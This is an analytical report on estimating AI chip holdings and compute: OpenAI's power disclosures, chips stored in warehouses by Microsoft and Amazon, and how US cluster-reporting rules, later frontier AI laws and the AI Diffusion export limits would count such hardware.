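When a company discloses its total compute, outsiders don't need to find every site. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. Over those two years, electrical power rose 9.5-fold and computing capacity rose about 17-fold.

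The difference comes from newer chips, which do more operations per watt. With Epoch AI's figures for server power and its overhead of 1.14, the conversion works out as follows:

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 926 W | 0.32 | 340 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,454 W | 1 | 690 |
| B200 in a GB200 system | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| B300 in a GB300 system | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 1,140 |

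OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could have powered about 1.3 million H100e if the fleet were all H100s, or about 2.3 million if it were all GB200s. The real fleet was a mixture, because OpenAI rents chips on long contracts and keeps the older ones. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia had sold earlier, offset by the deployment lag. A longer lag means fewer Blackwells in the 2025 additions, and so less compute from the same power.

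The same effect changes the ranking of data centers. By Epoch AI's current figures, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any known AI data center, at 1,037 megawatts, but it has 818,000 H100e compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2. Which site counts as the largest therefore depends on whether a threshold is set in megawatts or in operations per second.

The 90 percent interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to IT power. If they refer to total facility power, the estimate would be just over 1 million H100e. Rounding matters less for recent years, since an error of 50 megawatts is a quarter of the 2023 figure but under 3 percent of the 2025 figure.

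Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing that spending by rental prices gives about 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power, and 506,000 for the end of 2024, about 30 percent above the power estimate for that date. I would not read too much into the close match for 2025, but the two methods use different inputs, so their rough agreement makes an error of a factor of two unlikely.

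Neither estimate counts the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise either figure by up to about 25 percent. OpenAI didn't control those chips and couldn't have switched them to training. A rule on chip holdings would need to specify which company such chips count toward.

At the end of 2025, Abilene's two running buildings had about 255,000 H100e, roughly 15 percent of OpenAI's compute. Someone who knew exactly what was running at Abilene, the company's best-known site, would still not have known about most of its compute.

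### Research, training and serving users

OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. That puts about 900,000 H100e in R&D at the end of the year. In 2024 the R&D share was higher, but most of it went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. If final runs also used less than half of R&D compute in 2025, they used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total compute over the year. A single run could still have used more than a quarter for a few weeks.

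These are the best recent public figures, and they come from spending reports, not usage logs. The evidence for the other developers is thinner. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Epoch AI estimates that 1.6 million of the roughly 3.4 million H100e Google had running at the end of 2025 were for its AI lab, Google DeepMind. That figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because it is unclear how much compute Google's other uses take. Meta also needs chips for the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's AI lab gets between a third and four-fifths of its running compute.

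SpaceX reports its "nameplate compute draw", which is the number of installed chips multiplied by their power draw, including the rest of the server. According to the filing, it does not represent actual consumption or utilization. The measure reached 1.0 gigawatt for the two Colossus sites together at the end of March 2026, while Epoch AI's figures for early April add up to 830 megawatts. One possible reason for the gap is that SpaceX had already installed some chips for the next expansion that Epoch AI did not count as running until June.

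### Limits on a training run

An estimate of a site's installed compute can give an upper limit on the training done there. Abilene's 1.02 million H100e, running at 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about 34 hours and about 6 × 10^27 in 90 days, so a claim that OpenAI had completed a run of 10^28 operations there in 90 days would be hard to believe. In late September 2025, when only Building 1 was full, 10^26 operations would have taken 11 or 12 days.

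A site's compute ceiling is little help in telling whether a developer has crossed a training-run threshold. If a site can reach 10^26 operations in a day and a half, a small share of its chips can get there given more time, and overhead images don't show which chips are training and which are serving users. Electricity records would help a little. Large AI data centers draw on average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so the records could show that a site was busy, but not whether it was training one model, running thousands of small experiments or answering customers.

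The ceiling also applies only to training confined to that site. A developer could spread a run over several data centers, including some that nobody has mapped. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's installed AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Many of the missing sites are under 100 megawatts, but each could hold tens of thousands of modern chips.

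Satellite images can't show who is using the compute either. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the compute at Colossus 1, which xAI had built for itself. Epoch AI found no major change at the site between February and mid-June, apart from some new solar panels. Without Anthropic's announcement, an outside observer would have continued to attribute more than 220,000 chips to xAI.

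## Chips in warehouses: Microsoft and Amazon, 2025 to 2026

Chips in storage need no cooling, so satellite images can't reveal them. Outsiders know about them mostly from executives' remarks and leaked documents. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the BG2 podcast that the biggest issue was "not a compute glut, but it's power". Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reports that Microsoft had chips in inventory that it couldn't install because it lacked finished buildings with enough electricity and water. Nadella did not say how many chips were waiting, or for how long.

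Chips end up waiting because buyers order them while the data center is still under construction, and if the building is late, the chips arrive first. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. In New Jersey, for example, the developer DataOne planned to have 100 megawatts ready for the cloud company Nebius by the end of 2025, but only about 25 megawatts had power in mid-December. If Nebius had received enough GB300 chips for the full 100 megawatts on the original schedule, it could not have run about 34,000 of them.

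A "power shortage" can mean that the grid lacks capacity, as at a planned site in Essex that might not get enough power until the early to mid-2030s. Microsoft reportedly dropped its plan to be the main customer there (Slashdot, *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up*, 2026). It can also mean that the grid has the power but too few workers are available to connect it. 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Amazon paid for workers' housing in West Texas because plumbers and electricians were scarce. Amazon also tracks power it has secured but could still lose, for instance by missing a construction milestone.

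### Microsoft's 2.2 million chips

In August 2026 the Guardian reported, from internal documents, that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips installed in mid-2026. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) reports that Microsoft rejected the Guardian's estimates as inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions. Microsoft does not publish a count and gave no figure of its own in response.

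The Guardian compared the 2.2 million with the number of chips that Microsoft's data centers ought to hold. *Баланс не сходится* (ServerNews, 2026, in Russian) explains the calculation. Microsoft had about 5 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2024 and said it had since added about 5 more. If all 10 gigawatts were for AI, the data centers would hold about 6.4 million chips. A more cautious estimate adds the same 5 gigawatts to 1.23 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2024, which gives about 4 million.

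Both versions assume, probably wrongly, that all the new capacity was for AI. In September Bloomberg reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were centered on AI chips. The rest runs ordinary servers, which AI products also need. So Microsoft probably never bought most of the chips that make up the gap between 2.2 million and 4 or 6.4 million. An installed count also cannot show whether the missing chips are in a warehouse, because, as ServerNews points out, a low count could equally mean that Microsoft has finished buildings and too few chips to fill them.

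The documents' figure for Blackwell chips is better evidence of storage. Nvidia's public statements suggest that Microsoft should have had about a million Blackwells, but the documents list fewer than half that many as installed. If all the others were in storage, they would amount to more than 1.2 million H100e and need over a gigawatt of IT power. But the internal count may leave out data centers that Microsoft runs for OpenAI, and the one-million figure is an outside estimate.

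Ed Zitron, a writer and prominent critic of the AI boom, worked with the Guardian on its investigation. He adds in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) that the 2.2 million chips were worth around $50 billion and accounted for 1.993 gigawatts. The dollar figure is plausible, because it comes to about $22,700 a chip, at the low end of the price range for an H100. The power figure comes to only 906 watts a chip, well below the roughly 1,450 watts of IT power that an H100 needs. Since Zitron describes the fleet as mostly H100s and H200s, his power figure probably covers little more than the chips themselves, and the whole fleet would then need over 3 gigawatts. Bloomberg's figure of 2 gigawatts may be too low for the same reason, but both 2 and 3 gigawatts are far below 12 gigawatts.

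Company sources also said that Microsoft's total number of chips had barely changed in a year, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026). Computing power could still have grown. For example, replacing 400,000 A100s with the same number of GB200 chips would have added almost 900,000 H100e without changing the total.

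Microsoft's public figures don't settle the matter either. In July it reported adding 31 data centers and another gigawatt of capacity in one quarter, and said customers quickly took up the new cloud capacity. But it did not say how much of the gigawatt was for AI chips. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (2026) reports that Microsoft turned customers away for lack of capacity and plans to reach more than 38 gigawatts by 2032. The lost customers are good evidence that Microsoft was short of running compute, but that could be true whether or not it had many uninstalled chips in storage.

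### Amazon takes its racks early

In October 2026 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon emails from August about a new process called Early Rack Receipt. According to *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026), Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion more each month "for the foreseeable future". Some of its data centers had room for more racks but not enough power to turn them on, so finished racks went to intermediary warehouses. At least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for getting the racks into data centers.

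Amazon used to take ownership of a rack only when it reached a data center, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). It now takes ownership and pays earlier so that scarce hardware doesn't go to another buyer. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice". SecurityDog's German summary of the report, *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (2026), adds that the spokesperson confirmed Amazon regularly stores hardware near its sites but denied that the company as a whole lacked a plan for installing it.

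These accounts are compatible. The emails contain delivery forecasts, not a warehouse count, and one team's difficulty in August may have been over by October. But "staging" could mean a wait of three days or six months, and Amazon hasn't said which. Some of the racks may have waited just as long under the old process, but on a supplier's premises and at the supplier's expense. If so, Amazon's holdings would have jumped in August without any change in how quickly chips came into use.

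### What $5 billion of racks amounts to

At roughly $3 to $4 million for a rack of 72 chips, and with Epoch AI's figures of 2.53 H100e and 2,216 watts per chip, the expected deliveries work out as follows:

| | August: $5 billion | Each later month: $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1,250–1,667 | 750–1,000 |
| Chips | 90,000–120,000 | 54,000–72,000 |
| H100e | 228,000–304,000 | 137,000–182,000 |
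| IT power | 199–266 MW | 120–160 MW |

The power estimate includes networking and other equipment outside the racks. Daily AI Bites, a small news site, puts the peak draw of one GB300 rack at 120 kilowatts. At that rate, the August racks alone would need 150 to 200 megawatts.

Amazon's August delivery would fill about two of the eight buildings at Abilene, one of the largest AI data centers in the world. At 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed, the same chips could perform 10^26 operations in five to six and a half days.

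Not all of these chips were necessarily idle. The $5 billion is what Amazon expected to receive before final deployment, and only some of the racks were waiting for power. With steady deliveries, the amount in storage depends on how long the average rack waits:

value in storage = monthly deliveries × average wait in months

At $3 billion a month, an average wait of two weeks would keep about $1.5 billion of racks in storage at any time. An average wait of three months would keep $9 billion there, or 410,000 to 546,000 H100e.

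Amazon seems to be adding enough power overall. A full year of deliveries at $3 billion a month would need about 1.4 to 1.9 gigawatts. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* quotes Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, saying the company had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in 12 months. Amazon's ordinary servers and its own Trainium chips also need a share of that, and racks meant for one site can't use power at another. Still, the comparison suggests the main problem is matching racks to powered sites at the right time, which would mean waits of months rather than years.

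### How many chips are idle

Zitron thinks the problem is far larger. He argues that Nvidia's revenue growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by cloud companies that take years to install the chips. He puts the value of GPUs in warehouses at over $200 billion and the companies' construction in progress at over $374 billion.

"Construction in progress" is an accounting category for assets that a company has paid for but not yet put into service. It can include half-finished buildings, substations and cooling plants as well as chips in a warehouse, so the total can't show how many chips are waiting to be installed.

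Even Zitron's $200 billion doesn't imply that most chips wait for years. At about $39,000 each, it would buy 5.1 million Blackwells, or 13 million H100e, about 40 percent of the roughly 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026. With the stock of sold chips growing 2.6-fold a year, a wait of a little over six months for every chip would leave 40 percent idle. That wait is just beyond the top of Epoch AI's range for the deployment lag.

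Evidence from the largest sites also makes a wait of years seem unlikely. Abilene was running about 100,000 Blackwells by the end of 2025, a year after Nvidia's first large sales of them, and CoreWeave had only about 8 percent of its computing power waiting then. Some buyers, possibly including Microsoft, could still be much slower than others.

Zitron had earlier searched for Microsoft's data centers in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. He found at most about 342 megawatts running at the company's two flagship "Fairwater" sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and many other announced projects that had barely begun. In May he asked Microsoft where the rest of its claimed capacity was, and a representative promised a reply but never sent one. His list of unfinished projects is useful, but a search of announcements easily misses leased buildings, as he partly acknowledges. His figure for Atlanta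 comes from permits for backup generators, which can understate the power of a large AI site.

The same article makes a more serious error in converting 2.96 gigawatts of IT power into about 284,600 H100s. Zitron doubts that Microsoft had room even for that many. His conversion implies 10,400 watts per chip, which is about what a server with eight H100s draws, so he seems to have counted servers as chips. The correct figure is around 2 million H100s.

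SemiAnalysis, which Knuhtsen and colleagues write for, disputes that construction is badly behind. It rejects a widely repeated claim that developers would delay or cancel half of the US data center capacity planned for 2026. That claim goes back to an estimate that only about 5 of 12 gigawatts were under construction. By SemiAnalysis's count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than that under way. Over six months, Knuhtsen and colleagues changed their end-2026 forecast by about 1 percent for North American data centers that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those they lease. Most of the canceled projects were speculative, and their developers had never ordered equipment.

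This is fairly strong evidence about buildings, although SemiAnalysis sells the data behind it. A stable forecast means buildings are going up about when SemiAnalysis expected. It is much weaker evidence about chips, because a company can still buy more chips than its buildings will have room for. The forecast also dates from June, before the governor of Texas ordered an audit in late 2026 of every data center project seeking a grid connection. Data Center World reports that BloombergNEF thinks the audit puts about 20 percent of the US pipeline at risk. The projects total nearly 50 gigawatts, so many must be years from needing chips, and the audit probably matters more for future purchases than for racks already in storage.

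High rental prices are consistent with either a small or a large stock of chips in storage, though they are sometimes offered as evidence that few chips are idle. An index of what smaller cloud companies charge for a B200 stood at $6.01 an hour in October 2026, about 40 percent above its January low. Demand for running chips was clearly strong, which counts against the idea that companies had bought chips nobody wanted. But a shortage of power would also raise rental prices, as 龙 argues, because chips in storage do nothing to meet demand.

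At $6.01 an hour, a B200 rented out around the clock would earn about $13,000 in a quarter, roughly a third of its purchase price. Electricity and other costs would take part of that, and a large customer would pay a lower rate. Even so, an owner with spare power has a strong reason to install chips at once. If chips stay in a warehouse for months, the most likely explanation is that the owner can't run them.

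Nvidia probably has the best information on how many chips have no data center to go into. The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck* quotes Jensen Huang as saying that the company tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world", a shell being a building ready for equipment. Comparing this data with Nvidia's deliveries would give a decent estimate of the number of such chips, but Nvidia has published no such comparison.

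On the public evidence, an average wait of one to two quarters still looks much more likely than a wait of years. Even the shorter wait would mean that 7 to 12 million of the about 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026 were not yet running.

### A reserve with a known owner

The warehouses are legal and involve little secrecy. Microsoft and Amazon bought the chips openly and can say how many they have. The stored chips are difficult for a regulator because they could start running much sooner than chips that still have to be made. Making and selling a chip takes months, while racks in storage need only transport, installation and power. Filling the first building at Abilene took about three months, with deliveries arriving during that time.

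Power limits how quickly an owner can use such a reserve, but several buildings may get power at about the same time. Owners can also bring in their own generators, as xAI did in Memphis, or remove older chips from a hall that already has power. Replacing H100s with GB300s raises computing power per megawatt by about 65 percent. The swap would usually require new cooling and wiring, since a GB300 rack draws more than three times as much power as a standard H100 rack. The owner could then store or sell the H100s.

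A halt to chip sales would therefore take effect slowly. If sales had stopped in mid-2026, running compute could still have grown as owners installed the chips they already had. It could have grown by nearly 30 percent assuming a one-quarter lag between shipment and installation, or by more than 60 percent assuming a two-quarter lag.

A stock threshold that covered only running chips would leave out reserve chips until their owner switched them on. The count could also fluctuate even if the company's number of chips stayed the same. The utility Entergy warned Amazon in 2026 that it would have to start cutting off power to the company's Mississippi data centers at peak times, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*. A site without backup power would then drop out of a count of running chips for a few hours.

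Counting chips by ownership avoids both problems, but the result depends on who holds the title. Amazon's new process moved racks onto its books earlier. In October the Financial Times reported that Amazon was seeking to sell about $8 billion of other chips, made by Nvidia, to a separate investment vehicle in which it would hold no shares, and rent them back. The sale would take those chips off Amazon's books. The amount matches the deliveries Amazon expected for August and September, but the chips in the deal were reportedly already running in more than a dozen data centers. A threshold based on ownership would assign them to the investment vehicle, although Amazon would still decide what ran on them.

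## Reporting thresholds: the US cluster rule and the laws that followed

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first US attempt to track compute. It required reports from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". A cluster is a group of machines networked closely enough to work on one job. A company that sold its chips to an investment vehicle and rented them back would probably still have had to report them, because the cluster would remain in its own building. The vehicle might have had to report the cluster too, because it would have acquired it.

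The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect the location and total computing power of each cluster. Until the department set its own thresholds, developers also had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The cluster requirement covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", with networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

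In January 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developers. In September it proposed a rule that would make the reports quarterly. The rule would have covered anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of a computing cluster" above 10^20 operations per second, with machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that two machines without a direct link still belong to the same cluster if they connect through other machines.

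President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule written to carry it out.

### How many chips make a reportable cluster

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so about 50,500 of them reach 10^20 operations per second. At 16 bits it takes twice as many, about 101,000. BIS excluded speed gained by skipping zeros and counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, but it did not specify a bit length. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the faster 8-bit figure. A company could have argued for the 16-bit figure because the maximum was "for AI training", which developers in 2024 still did mostly at 16 bits.

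xAI had 100,000 H100s running at Colossus 1 nine days before BIS published its proposal. That cluster was nearly twice the threshold at 8 bits and 1 percent below it at 16 bits, so whether the rule covered it would have depended on which precision was used. BIS could have avoided this by using TPP, its own export-control measure. A threshold of 800 million TPP would have equaled about 50,500 H100s at either precision.

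Newer chips reach the threshold in a much smaller space. About 20,000 B200s would be enough, or roughly 278 racks of 72. They would need about 42 megawatts of IT power, compared with about 73 megawatts for the H100s.

### Four ways to hold the same chips

Suppose a US company owns 60,000 H100s, which together can perform about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. Whether it had to report them would depend on where they were and how they were connected.

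| Holding | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Racks in a warehouse | Probably no report until work on the cluster begins | Report at the next quarterly date if the company plans to build the cluster within six months |
| Racks installed and networked, without power | Report | Report, usually in advance as a planned cluster |
| Running cluster | Report for as long as the company possesses it | Report when the company builds or acquires it, with less certainty afterwards |
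| 20,000 chips at each of three sites | No report | Report only if fast enough "data center networking" joins the sites |

The order set no reporting dates of its own, which is why the last column is more specific about timing.

It is doubtful whether chips in a warehouse count, because both definitions describe connected machines. The word "potential" in the order might support a broader reading, but the order's technical conditions refer to a networked cluster. The proposed rule's duty to report plans would have covered most stored racks, but not those with no installation date, such as the racks at Amazon for which one team had no clear forecast. A company that didn't know when it would get power could therefore have held several clusters' worth of chips without reporting any.

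Installed racks are simpler because their theoretical maximum computing capacity depends on the chips, not the electricity supply. A cluster would therefore count in full before anyone switched it on, which seems sensible because the power may be connected at short notice.

The proposed rule was less clear about clusters that were already running. "Acquiring", "developing" and "coming into possession" all describe events, so read literally, they would not apply to a company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect and had no plans to expand it. BIS's explanation of the rule also included companies that "have developed" such clusters, so a final version would have needed to reconcile the two. After its first notification, a company with nothing new to report would have confirmed this for seven quarters and then stopped filing.

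Neither text specified whether renting a cluster counts as possessing it. When Anthropic rented all the compute at Colossus 1 in 2026, the chips stayed in the same building under the same owner. A tenant in that position may not "possess" the cluster, although it decides what runs there. If it planned to train a large enough model, it would still have had to report the training run.

The order would have missed the three smaller sites, because none of them reaches 10^20 by itself. BIS dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center, but it didn't explain whether a long-distance cable counts as data center networking. It also raised the minimum network speed, so machines joined at 200 Gbit/s would have met the order's condition but might not have met the rule's. If the three sites could work together as efficiently as one, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 28 days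 at 35 percent of peak speed.

### How much warning a report would give

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 35 percent of its peak, would reach the model threshold in about a month:

10^26 operations / (0.35 × 10^20 operations per second) = 2.86 million seconds, or about 33 days

This assumes that the developer trains at the precision used to rate the cluster. If 50,500 H100s met the threshold at 8 bits but trained at 16 bits, the run would take about 66 days.

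Under the proposed rule, notifications were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each had to cover plans for the next six months. A company that planned well ahead would therefore first report a cluster between three and six months before acquiring it. BIS did not define "acquiring". If it meant taking delivery, and installation took another quarter, BIS would have six to nine months' warning before training could start. If companies dated the acquisition from when the machines were connected, BIS would have only three to six months.

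The duty to report plans matters more here than the exact wording on possession. Without that duty, a company could connect a cluster on 16 July, pass 10^26 operations on 18 August, and not have to file until 15 October, 58 days later. The same delay could occur under the proposed rule if the company made its plans late, for example by buying a cluster that was already running.

The first notification would also have been short. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's security, safety tests and planned training, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, almost as long as the training run. The proposed rule did not let BIS delay the run while it waited, so early notice would mainly have given officials time to ask questions or seek other powers.

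Clusters well below the threshold can also complete a training run of 10^26 operations within a few months. BIS would have learned of such a run only because the proposed rule separately required notice of training above that amount.

The largest sites can now cross the training threshold very soon after they are switched on. Abilene has about 20 times the capacity set by the cluster threshold and could reach 10^26 operations in less than two days. For a site that size, a report filed when the chips first run gives almost no warning, so only a report of the purchase or construction is much use.

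### What later laws count

Later laws have mostly kept the training-run threshold and dropped the one for clusters.

| Law or bill | What it counts or covers | Duty tied to hardware held or installed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations | None | Model duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | None | In effect since January 2026 |
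| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 training operations | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 training operations, with revenue and spending tests for larger developers | None in its coverage thresholds | In committee, with a revised version also proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | None reported | Introduced on 3 December |
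| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, before internal or external use | Possible limits on "inputs" | Discussion draft |

The EU treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that it will. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second, at 35 percent utilization, would reach that total in a little over three days. The notice could therefore come after training had passed the threshold, unless the developer knew from its plans that it would.

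California and New York count compute in much the same way and reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California is still deciding how to implement its law, and Ziosi and colleagues (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) expect its choices to matter well beyond the state.

Both laws bind only model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have placed duties on compute providers. It would have required operators of clusters that met the 10^20 threshold to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, but it would not have given the state a list of every large cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

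Revenue tests can exempt a developer with a great deal of hardware. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the result the "Ilya loophole", because a company with plenty of capital and no revenue could train a frontier model without owing anything. (Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised billions of dollars before selling a product.)

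The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) removes that exemption for its basic duties. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. More demanding duties apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

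Of the bill's thresholds, the spending test comes closest to counting hardware. It includes money "paid or incurred", regardless of how the company accounts for it, so chips bought for training would probably count before anyone installed them. At about $39,000 each, $1 billion would buy roughly 25,600 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 65,000 H100s, which is more than the old cluster threshold. But a company that had spent the money would still owe no report if it had not yet begun a large enough training run.

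The FRONTIER Act would let its regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). This protects smaller developers as chips get cheaper. But if better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute, those models could fall below the threshold.

The original FRONTIER Act was referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, but Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the first version, has not formally joined the new one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with its two newer rivals and mentions no hardware report in any of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require government approval before the release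 of an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act could go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, presents the act as a minimum standard that states could exceed. According to Hashim and colleagues, the later draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require developers to set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". To limit compute, an obvious input, CAISI would have to decide whether to count chips bought, chips installed or operations used in training, and then find a way to count them.

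Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about four times as large by then. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but using those powers well would still require knowing what was being trained and where.

### Arguments over hardware reports

Hardware reports would make governments less reliant on developers to disclose their own training runs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments should know about large data centers so that nobody can carry out a frontier run undetected. Auditors could later receive anonymized usage reports and send timed cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip too busy to respond may be part of an undeclared run. These checks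 first require a fairly complete list of the hardware.

Chips are also easier to trace than training runs. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in the chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use product on the nuclear export control list. A regulator could compare a company's hardware report with sales records and satellite images, instead of depending on the company's own logs.

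The reporting burden is a fairly weak objection to the rule as proposed. BIS expected the rule to cover zero to 15 companies and to take 5,000 hours a year in total, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. It would cover many more companies if the threshold never changed. The roughly 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026 could make up about 600 clusters at the threshold, though many of those chips are in much larger sites or in smaller ones that would not qualify.

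Commerce could have updated the threshold, and would eventually have had to. Belfield thought training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations might be possible by 2030. A cluster of 10^20 operations per second, at 35 percent utilization, would need about 180 years to complete one. Such a cluster might still train a dangerous model, but it would no longer stand out as a frontier site.

A stronger objection is that a leak could help competitors or foreign intelligence services. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Aerial images already show where many large data centers are, but they don't show a company's chip counts or its planned purchases for the next six months. The Defense Production Act, on which BIS relied, restricts disclosure, but it would not stop someone from breaking into the database.

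Hardware reports would also include chips that aren't used for training. A cluster used entirely to answer customers' questions has the same theoretical training capacity as an identical cluster building a new model, and OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025. Counting these chips seems acceptable if the only consequence is a few questions from BIS. It would be a larger problem if crossing the threshold triggered a limit, because a company might have to turn away customers without having trained anything.

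Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if distributed training let developers train frontier models across many smaller sites. A company could then stay below the cluster threshold at every site while its total compute was well above it. Adding up all of a company's chips would close that gap, as would some international registries. This total would also include the racks in warehouses, whether or not anyone had connected them.

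## Limits on exported volume: the AI Diffusion rule, the H20 and the H200

Export licensing lets a government count chips before they leave the country, regardless of what the buyer does with them afterwards. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule, which tried to use these counts to cap how much AI compute most of the world could buy. The next administration dropped the rule after four months and later set its own volume limit on sales to China.

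### What the Diffusion rule counted

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries with little more than a signed certification. China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. The rest, including India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, each received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would refuse further licenses.

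At about 15,800 TPP per H100, the allocation comes to about 50,000 H100s. It could instead cover about 20,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, enough to fill two-fifths of one building at Abilene. A country that gave the US government suitable assurances could get up to twice as much.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the allocation as a "permitted cumulative installed base", but BIS planned to measure it by adding up the TPP it had licensed to each country since the start of 2025. The total would therefore include licensed chips sitting in a warehouse and exclude chips exported in 2024, even if they were still running. BIS did require a purchase order with each application, which would have made it harder to use up a country's allocation with speculative requests.

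The other limits used different counts.

| Limit | Size | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 (about 50,000 H100s) | Chips licensed since the start of 2025 |
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (about 1,700 H100s) | Chips the buyer received that year |
| Cloud company approved for one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s) | "Installed base", minus chips lost, broken, moved or resold |
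| Cloud company from the US or a partner country, approved worldwide | 25 percent of its compute outside the partner group, 7 percent in any one country there | Chips transferred or installed, as a share of chips owned |
| The same, for US companies | 50 percent of its compute outside the US | Share on each reporting date |

Small orders needed no license, so they did not count against the country's allocation. BIS treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a company could not exceed the limit on small orders by splitting them among subsidiaries. But ten unrelated companies, each importing the maximum under this exception for three years, could have brought in about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the whole national allocation. A separate exception let manufacturers and distributors store chips abroad before delivering them to customers, provided they recorded how many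 entered and left each warehouse.

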